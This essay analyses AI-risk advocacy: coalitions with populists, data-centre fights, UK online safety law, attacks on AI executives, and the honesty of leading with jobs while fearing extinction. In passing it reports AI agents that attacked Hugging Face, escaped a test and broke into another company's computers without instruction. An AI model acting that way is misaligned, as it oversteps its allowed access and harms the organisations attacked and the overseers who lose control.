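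Predictions about jobs have a longer history of being wrong or misread. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might be able to do, but many reports treated the figure as a forecast of unemployment. Ten years later, more Americans had jobs than before. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals were still recruiting them in 2025.

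Hinton's mistaken 2016 prediction about radiologists matters to both kinds of outreach, since he is now among the best-known people warning about extinction. Listeners who remember it may reasonably discount his other predictions. AI could still displace workers, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2016. But his mistake is a good reason to tell audiences what has already happened to a particular group of workers, and to keep that separate from guesses about 2030.

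Errors about present harms also come to light sooner than errors about an AI takeover. If a campaigner exaggerates a data centre's water use at a planning meeting, the developer's engineer can correct her before the vote. A speaker who exaggerates the chance of a takeover may not be corrected for decades, unless he has predicted it by an earlier date.

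## Can a broad coalition keep the largest risks on its agenda?

A credible speaker may persuade a committee chair, but passing a law takes a majority, and parts of the AI industry are spending heavily to prevent strict laws. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, says it has raised $140 million. People who fear extinction could join forces with parents, unions and opponents of data centres, who outnumber them and are often angrier. These allies might help get the concern about extinction into law, or they might leave it out.

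### Why McCoy wants allies

Alex McCoy heads the left coalition at Humans First, an advocacy group. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes it as a conservative group that grew out of the Center for AI Safety. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, is a former leader of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

McCoy told Transformer in April 2026 that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone, and that it needs allies with power of their own, such as voters and workers. He argued that Congress will eventually pass a law on AI and that organised groups will shape it. If safety advocates stay out of politics, he said, the law won't address their concerns.

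He also thinks the subjects belong together. He calls job losses, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms" of one underlying problem, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. In his view, advocates who fear extinction are fighting the same problem from another angle. People angry about jobs may also be open to the larger worry. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films.

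Some evidence suggests that the wider backlash helps warnings about extinction spread. In September the AI researcher Jacob Coxon's warning of catastrophe went viral. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Geoffrey Hinton's warning in May 2023, when data centres were not yet a political issue and he had no public anger to draw on. But Coxon spoke two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which could explain the response just as well.

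### Why Leicht expects the larger partners to win

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie who writes about AI politics, had made the opposite case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Leicht argued that a popular movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful AI safety policy keeps changing.

One of his examples is a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when answering, so a model below the threshold might be more dangerous than one above it. Experts can quickly propose a new rule, but people who marched for the old one may see the change as a betrayal.

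The movement would also have trouble telling whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and keep the same goal, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling by a tenth. Leicht therefore expects such a movement to drift towards demands with visible results, such as protecting jobs or the environment.

He also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, he thinks partly because the public opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had organised the opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it astroturf, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a popular one. Radical protesters can help moderates, but mainly when the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult if they share funders.

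Leicht's most persuasive point, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, is about bargaining. He imagines a large AI bill with a few clauses on catastrophic risk. Industry lobbyists may be unable to defeat a popular bill on jobs or child safety, but they can still ask for the removal of one clause that few voters have heard of. A children's charity would then have to risk the whole bill to save a clause that AI safety groups wanted. It might even decide that these groups attract hostile lobbyists and stop inviting the groups to meetings.

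How much this matters depends on how often the clause would survive. Suppose a separate bill on catastrophic risk has a 5% chance of passing, while a popular AI bill has a 40% chance. If the clause survives in a quarter of the cases where the popular bill passes, it has a 10% chance of becoming law, twice that of the separate bill. If it survives in only a tenth of those cases, its chance is 4%. These figures are invented, but with them McCoy is right as long as the allies keep the clause more than one time in eight.

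Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on child-abuse images. He also proposed a deal in which Congress would override many state AI laws and, in return, pass strong federal rules for the most advanced models. McCoy calls Leicht's outlook "anti-politics". Leicht wanted the first talks to be private, but a leak would give every potential ally a reason to distrust safety groups.

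### The coalition of 2026

An early test of the two predictions came in March, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop data center construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent higher electricity prices.

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in this alliance. The bill never defines "safe". Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. On the other side, a reader's comment at Asterisk says the bill's conditions for lifting its export controls name AI safety and existential risks first, before workers and the environment.

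Sanders, the best-known populist in the coalition, later introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. He therefore became more concerned with extinction over the year, which one would not expect from Leicht's argument. But Sanders had met Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in February, and his successors on the left may not share his interest.

Others who oppose concentrated power want superintelligence left off the agenda. The security expert Bruce Schneier favours a populist campaign against concentrated wealth and power. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) says that when AI companies spend millions on elections, the result should not be "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only one mentioned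 "takeover" and under 1% mentioned existential risks.

McCoy could cite the same figures, since they may only show what happens when safety advocates don't take part. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried coalition-building or activism. If that is right, neither prediction has been properly tested.

### Six demands compared

A coalition can keep mentioning extinction in its speeches while asking for laws that would do nothing to reduce the risk. The table compares six common demands. The ratings are judgements about how each rule would probably work, which would depend heavily on the drafting.

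| Demand | Present harms | Concentrated power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Strong locally: prevents noise and pressure on water and power supplies | Mixed: slows large companies, but protects those that have already built | Limited: slows growth in computing power, but existing systems keep running |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Strong: protect a clearly defined group | Weak: companies keep their size and influence | Weak: cover products on sale, not systems used inside companies |
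| Incident reporting | Moderate: reveals patterns of harm after the event | Moderate: outsiders learn what only companies knew | Strong if it includes internal systems: officials hear of near misses |
| Independent audits | Moderate: can find bias or unsafe design early | Moderate: outsiders can check companies' claims | Potentially strong, if auditors can test internal systems and delay a release |
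| Compute limits | Weak: harmful systems already in use need little computing power | Mixed: restrain the leaders, but give great power to whoever grants exemptions | Potentially strong, until better methods need less computing power |
| Public ownership stakes | Moderate: profits could support displaced workers | Mixed: spread income, but give governments a reason to protect the companies | Weak or harmful: faster AI growth pays the public more |

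The demands the public is pushing hardest, on data centres and children, do little about loss of control. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht explained why worry about jobs could even make matters worse. Workers who fear replacement want to stop companies from deploying AI agents everywhere. A law could do that and still let developers build stronger systems and use them inside their own companies, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

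Public ownership also became popular in 2026, and both Sanders and President Trump proposed it in June. Leicht objected that if citizens' payments depend on the profits of a few AI developers, the government has a reason to protect those developers from competitors and strict rules. He would rather tax corporate profits in general.

Incident reporting and audits are the best common ground. One reporting law could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm herself and an agent that escaped from a test. But it would cover the agent only if it applied to systems that no customer has used, and lobbyists could remove that clause without most voters noticing.

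Three American states have passed laws of this kind. California's 2025 law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires yearly independent audits and passed with almost no votes against.

Specialists did much of the work on these laws, and Encode co-sponsored California's, which fits Leicht's argument. The wider public has been more useful in defending them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to protect the states' power to legislate, and Trump's executive order that December setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws met opposition in both parties. A broad coalition seems better at stopping a bill than at writing one, because its members can oppose the same bill for different reasons. Leicht says much the same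 about unions and child-safety groups.

### From Molly Russell to the Online Safety Act

Supporters of a broad coalition hope that lawmakers will later expand a law about a narrow harm to cover wider ones. Britain's Online Safety Act is a good test. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father, Ian, began speaking publicly in 2019 about what Instagram had shown her, and that spring the government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms.

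Much of the early discussion was about upsetting posts and how parents could protect their children from them. It gradually turned to the design of the platforms, whose software had chosen material for her. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The Act became law in October 2023.

The UK's Online Safety Act makes platforms assess the risks of illegal material and of harm to children, then reduce them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ministers can add priority offences without a new Act, and in 2026 the government extended the rules to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make intimate images of others on X.

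The law has also survived considerable opposition. Users evade its age checks, over half a million people signed a petition for repeal, and the party Reform UK calls it censorship. Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. Cross-party support for protecting children probably explains much of the law's survival.

So regulation prompted by a narrow harm did later cover other harms, including some from AI. But it has expanded to similar problems, in which an online service harms the people who use it or appear on it. An AI agent that escapes inside a laboratory may have no users. Ofcom could not deal with it under this Act without new powers and different expertise, although its requirement for risk assessments would be a useful model.

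The drafting also offers some support for Leicht's view, because the clauses with less public support were the ones dropped. Earlier versions would have required the largest platforms to address some legal material that harms adults. Ministers removed those duties in November 2022 after objections about free speech, but kept the protections for children.

Molly's death was also not the only cause of the Act, since the government had published plans for internet safety a month before she died. The Act passed almost six years after her death, and its main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025. If the fast forecasts of advanced AI are right, a campaign that started today with a narrow harm would reach loss of control too late.

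### When an issue belongs to one party

American climate policy shows how public pressure can fail. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported capping greenhouse gas emissions and letting companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. Companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying around the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

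Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022, and no Republican voted for it. Republicans cut back much of that law in 2025, after regaining power. Party conflict doesn't fully explain the delay, since lobbying and a deep recession also helped defeat a 2009 climate bill. But a law that only one party supports is at risk of repeal whenever the other party wins power.

Coalitions can also break up over a single project. Unions and environmentalists in the United States once worked together on wilderness and toxic workplaces. Loomis's *Why labor and environmental movements split* describes how the Keystone XL oil pipeline divided them, because building unions wanted the jobs and environmental groups wanted to stop it. Data centres could divide an AI coalition in the same way, since electricians get work building them.

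AI has not yet become one party's issue. Opposition to data centres reaches from New York, which has passed a statewide moratorium, to Hill County in conservative Texas. But by August Republicans had become more confident in AI and Democrats less so, which could be an early sign of a partisan split.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends that the field stick to one issue, find champions in both parties and give each party its own reasons to care. It argues that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing and that every extra cause makes it sound more so. A reader commenting at Transformer similarly warns that a left-wing "omnicause" would drive away right-wing populists, who could otherwise be moved by the prospect of permanent dependence on government payments.

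A speaker who sticks to one issue and says nothing about jobs or children gives up the subjects people are angriest about. Separate groups could avoid part of this problem by working toward the same goal independently. A conservative parents' group and a union can support the same bill on incident reporting without a joint manifesto, and each can explain it to its own members. McCoy and Kremer's group is trying something harder, which is to unite people from both sides under one name.

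### What the data-centre campaigns have won

Opponents of data centres have more victories than anyone else in the anti-AI coalition. By one count, they stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Legislators have proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) also reports dozens of blocked or delayed projects.

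The sums need some care because delayed projects may still be built. One or two decisions can also change the total enormously, since a single project in New Mexico has a stated value of $165 billion. Data centres face other obstacles besides opposition. In April, Transformer cited a Bloomberg estimate that almost half of those planned in the United States for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, partly because of a shortage of electrical equipment.

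These victories may not slow AI much, because companies can build elsewhere. Few sites offer a quick connection to enough electricity, but Leicht told ChinaTalk that Australia could add a few gigawatts fairly quickly. That would spread AI's infrastructure across countries, though the same few companies would control what ran on it.

It is also doubtful how many local campaigners would join a wider movement, since their complaints are mostly local, as Yglesias argued in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real* (2026). Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* adds that they may lose interest once they have stopped the project near their homes. Even a sympathetic article, by Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, fears that the focus on buildings hides the power of the companies that own them. (This Sanders is Nathan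 Sanders, not the senator.)

Campaigners gain experience and contacts. A resident who has learned to fill a council chamber could do it again over another issue if someone asked her, but nobody seems to have counted how many campaigners go on to work on another issue.

### Did AI matter in November?

Before the November 2026 congressional elections, observers disagreed about whether AI would affect them. In March, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) predicted that Trump's order against state AI laws would become a wedge issue, because it went against what voters in both parties wanted. Brookings expected democratic control of AI to be a central issue. Leicht thought the elections might be "fairly quiet" on AI, since many politicians had not yet decided what to say.

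Wiblin guessed afterwards that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans, which falls between these predictions. But anger about AI is hard to separate from anger about electricity bills. A better test than this guess would compare districts that had a large data-centre dispute with otherwise similar districts that had none. Even a clear effect would be weak evidence that anybody voted because of the risk of extinction.

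The campaign also strained the coalition. Transformer reported that safety advocates and progressives had been on opposite sides in primaries in North Carolina and California. One reader replied that progressives would permanently distrust Anthropic after it helped defeat Nida Allam, a progressive candidate. He thought trust could still hold the alliance together if safety advocates made real trades with the populist left and AI companies stopped trying to choose who wins elections.

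In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht identified the months between the midterms and the next primaries as the best time to pass a law. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any AI law in the next two years therefore needs either his signature or votes from many Republicans, and a coalition only of the left can't get either.

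Politicians can also satisfy popular demands without addressing the largest risks. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Trump's plan of March 2026 made gestures towards child safety and electricity prices while seeking to override state regulation of AI. A parent or a homeowner might be content with that plan, but it would offer nothing to someone worried about loss of control.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

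On April 10, 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the outer gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

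Naughton (2026), in *Tech bros, beware*, reports two more attacks that month. Two people shot at Altman's house two days later, and a city councillor in Indianapolis, who had spoken in favour of a data centre a few days earlier, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "No data centers". *AI populism's warning shots*, from jasmi.news, reports that most AI safety advocates condemned the attacks on Altman, but some Instagram users cheered them.

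One explanation is that the message itself may make violence look like self-defence to a listener who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone. Transformer accepts that a radicalised young man might reason this way, but puts more weight on the lack of political outlets. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. It argues that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

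The Indianapolis shooting fits neither explanation well. It concerned a data centre, so fear of extinction was probably not a motive. Opponents of data centres could also use public meetings, petitions and elections. The suspect in the first attack on Altman had also found a peaceful group to talk to, though it didn't have much influence.

The climate comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, while warnings about AI often name four or five people. Abortion is a less reassuring comparison, because it shows that political outlets don't prevent all violence, though they may reduce it. American opponents of abortion, many of whom believe it kills on a huge scale, have had the support of one of the two main parties for decades. Nearly all of them are peaceful, but attacks on abortion providers killed eleven people between 1993 and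 2015.

Officials could also overreact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a column about a police report that treated opponents of data centres as a possible threat and mentioned "more disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest. The columnist found few examples of violence by the movement. If police begin to watch people for attending planning meetings, some will stop attending and lose one way to voice their objections.

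Organisations can control what their own speakers say. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down, but frightened listeners can't be relied on to understand them that way.

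## Is it honest to open with one concern while holding another?

Sherman says his words about burning down labs went further than he meant. Other speakers leave out some of what they believe. For example, a university organiser who mainly fears human extinction might advertise a talk on AI and graduate jobs because twice as many students come. Everything she tells them about jobs is true, but whether she is being honest depends on what else she tells them and when.

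### Ordering, omission and denial

A speaker whose main concern is extinction could start with jobs and get to extinction half an hour later, which is only a choice of order. If she talks about jobs and never mentions extinction, she leaves out her main reason for being there. If a student asks whether she thinks AI might kill everyone and she says no, she is lying.

That last answer is a lie. Few people would object to starting with jobs, since teachers begin with something the class already understands. The disagreement is about leaving the other concern out. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour argue in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying. They were criticising people in AI safety who privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported "responsible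 scaling policies", under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models improve. Such silence can make a view look rarer than it is, and Leahy and Alfour, who wanted a halt, kept hearing that most of the field disagreed with them.

A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay replied that most people would call this misleading but not a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy is honest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can ask for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't pretend elsewhere that $15 is what she really wants.

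In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. On this definition people can lie by accident, so it is a poor basis for accusing anyone, but the organiser can use it to check what she tells students. If they go home thinking that the group exists to help graduates find work, they are wrong in a way she could have predicted.

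No speaker can list all her beliefs. The most important ones to disclose are those that would change what a listener decides to do. A student who only listens has lost an hour, but one who gives up her Saturdays or picks a master's degree because of the talk might have chosen differently if she had known more. The speaker should therefore state her main concern before she asks for any serious commitment, which in practice means before the sign-up sheet goes round.

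Accusations of hiding beliefs can also be wrong. Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, who replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Another commenter thought many supporters of scaling policies believed other measures could bring the risk below 10% without a halt, in which case their moderate statements reflected their actual views.

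Commenters also questioned how open Leahy and Alfour were themselves. ControlAI was then campaigning against scaling policies without naming anyone behind it, and had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano. Its website later named Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. One commenter defended anonymous campaigning because it protects people from unfair retaliation. But a student deciding whether to join a group may want to know who runs it as much as which risks those people fear.

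### The case for saying it plainly

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for saying so bluntly. The first was that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a weaker version in public, so nobody was stating the view candidly. The second was that audiences know when somebody is manipulating them. The third was that only the full message would persuade anyone to take such a drastic step. MIRI accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it for a while.

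The need for drastic action is the best of these reasons, but whether it applies depends on what the speaker wants. No government is likely to shut down an industry to protect entry-level jobs. A speaker who wants incident reporting or audits is asking for much less, and can give less alarming reasons for it.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four objections to hiding a fear of superintelligence behind concerns about job losses or data centres' water use. Listeners notice, because a speaker's arguments about a subject they consider secondary tend to be slightly off. Hiding the fear is probably unnecessary. Laws about those issues won't stop superintelligence. And there may not be enough time to lead people gently from one subject to the next.

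Soares's evidence that hiding is unnecessary includes a story from his MIRI essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out, and that it could start in as little as three years.

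Before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky also sought comments from about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares himself reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. ControlAI's signatures are better evidence that politicians will accept plain talk, because the signatories gave their support publicly.

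Soares also advised the people drafting California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks a bill that mainly required annual reports made the danger look unreal, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for so little. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that what happened fits both accounts.

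None of this is a reason to avoid talking about jobs first. Soares accepts that job loss is a real problem and that speakers could win support by showing where the issues overlap. An organiser who spends ten minutes on jobs and forty on extinction hasn't hidden anything, though if time is short, she has ten fewer minutes for extinction.

### Side roads

Sherman told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. No one knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to drop out of college and work in construction. Sherman would go straight to these worries. He thinks people already feel that AI companies are changing their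 lives without asking, and that convincing them they can make a difference matters more than convincing them superintelligence is bad.

Sherman has told a journalist that he uses other issues as side roads to his main concern, but a family in Ohio probably hasn't read the interview. To be honest with them, he would have to tell them too, and the father may not like hearing that his job is one of those side roads.

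Honesty is easier for organisers who care about both subjects. Singh, the trainer of video makers, grew up in India and is frustrated by safety work that gives people like him no voice. He also says he can explain catastrophic risks to his parents, so he could open with either subject and mean it. An organiser who isn't sure whether she cares about both could ask herself if she would still give up an evening to talk about jobs, knowing that it would never lead anyone to worry about extinction. If she wouldn't, she is using jobs to get people to worry about extinction, and she should tell them so.

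The philosopher Sebo (2024) asks whether effective altruism is "esoteric", meaning that its members do not openly state their ultimate aim. He tentatively concludes that it partly is, because doing the most good requires people to use that aim to select more immediate ones. But choosing an immediate aim isn't deceptive in itself. A campaigner who works for incident reporting because she fears extinction can say so openly.

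### When recruits find out

Effective altruists have already tried something like the jobs opening on a large scale. For years their popular books and talks were mostly about global poverty, while many of the movement's leaders cared most about AI. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) analysed 4,836 online texts from the movement's organisations, members and funders, and concluded that leaders deliberately gave the public one message and committed members another. The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured its outreach as a funnel, and the report on the movement's 2017 survey placed poverty at the top of the funnel and AI towards the bottom.

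Some members discussed the tactic openly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately understandable as good. Ten years later he co-wrote a book with human extinction in its title. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI filled their introductions to effective altruism with poverty examples, and asked effective altruists to say which cause they thought was best.

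The leaders never hid their interest in AI. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI at or near the top of its public list of problems since 2016, so it would be unfair to accuse the movement of denying this interest. Many members also changed their minds for reasons they still think are good. But a student who had read only one popular book could easily have missed the movement's interest in AI.

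Gleiberman quotes recruits who reacted very differently. One had come for the poverty charities and took several years to accept the arguments about existential risk, but "never felt duped", because willingness to change causes was an important part of effective altruism. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed with the focus on the far future when he discovered it in 2016, but was uneasy that the public message was so different. He compared it, with some exaggeration, to a conspiracy or a church. His discomfort is worth taking seriously because he agreed with the conclusion. Both were still posting about the movement years after joining, and recruits who felt cheated and left would be much harder to find.

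Surveys give only hints about trust. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that in the winter of 2023–24, among effective altruists who gave a reason for being dissatisfied with the movement, 22% called its choice of causes a very important reason, and 16% said the same of an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. But people can dislike a group's priorities without feeling misled. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 86% of those still around to answer thought they were likely to be involved in three years, and their answers varied little with how highly they ranked AI. Nobody seems to have compared recruits who knew the movement's priorities from the start with recruits who found out later.

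Suppose 40 students join an organiser's group if she leaves out extinction, and 30 join if she mentions it. Leaving it out gives her a larger group only if fewer than 10 of the 40 quit when they find out about her other concern. This doesn't count the effect of what those who quit tell their friends.

Outsiders also find out when a movement opens with one concern while holding another. In 2024 the technology site Techdirt published *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, whose full title describes a move from global poverty to "AI doomerism". An accusation like that affects the whole movement, including people such as Brennan who had asked others to speak plainly years before.

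### Three openings for one meeting

The same introductory meeting could honestly begin in any of three ways. One speaker might start with a single dominant AI:

> "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. I'm afraid that one system could get so far ahead of every other, and of us, that nobody can switch it off. I think it could kill everyone. Plenty of experts think I'm wrong, and I'll tell you why."

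He has to believe that one system could plausibly get that far ahead, and many people who fear AI don't believe that. If he expects many systems to push people aside over decades but tells this story because it grips an audience, he is misleading them, as the organiser with the jobs poster might be. By the end of the talk, he should have given his rough odds and explained that people discovered the break-in and that the agents gained no lasting control. A student who changed her degree after the talk could fairly complain if she later learned that he had privately put the chance at 2%.

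Another could start with concentrated power:

> "A general who wants to take over a country needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it. A boss needs staff, and staff can walk out. If AI does those jobs, a few people could run everything, and the rest of us would have no way to stop them. Who should control these systems, and what if nobody can?"

This speaker has to believe that powerful people are dangerous even when their AI obeys them perfectly. By the end, she should say which of her two questions worries her more, who funds the group, and whether she would accept strict central control of AI to prevent a takeover. Otherwise, a volunteer who joined to help break up the big AI companies could fairly complain if the group backed a single government project.

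The organiser with the jobs poster could begin like this:

> "Who's applied for a job this term and heard nothing back? I can't tell you AI is the reason, but some firms now give it work they used to give graduates, and I expect more will. That matters to me, but I'm here mainly because the companies that build AI want it to do everybody's job, and I'm afraid they'll lose control of it. I'm going to talk about both."

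She can say this if jobs really matter to her. She has given her main reason in the first minute, so she still needs to tell the students only how the group uses its volunteers' time. If every project is about extinction, a graduate who stays behind to ask about hiring could fairly complain that she used his job search to fill the room. She should tell him what the projects are about before he signs up, and be ready to name a group that works on jobs.
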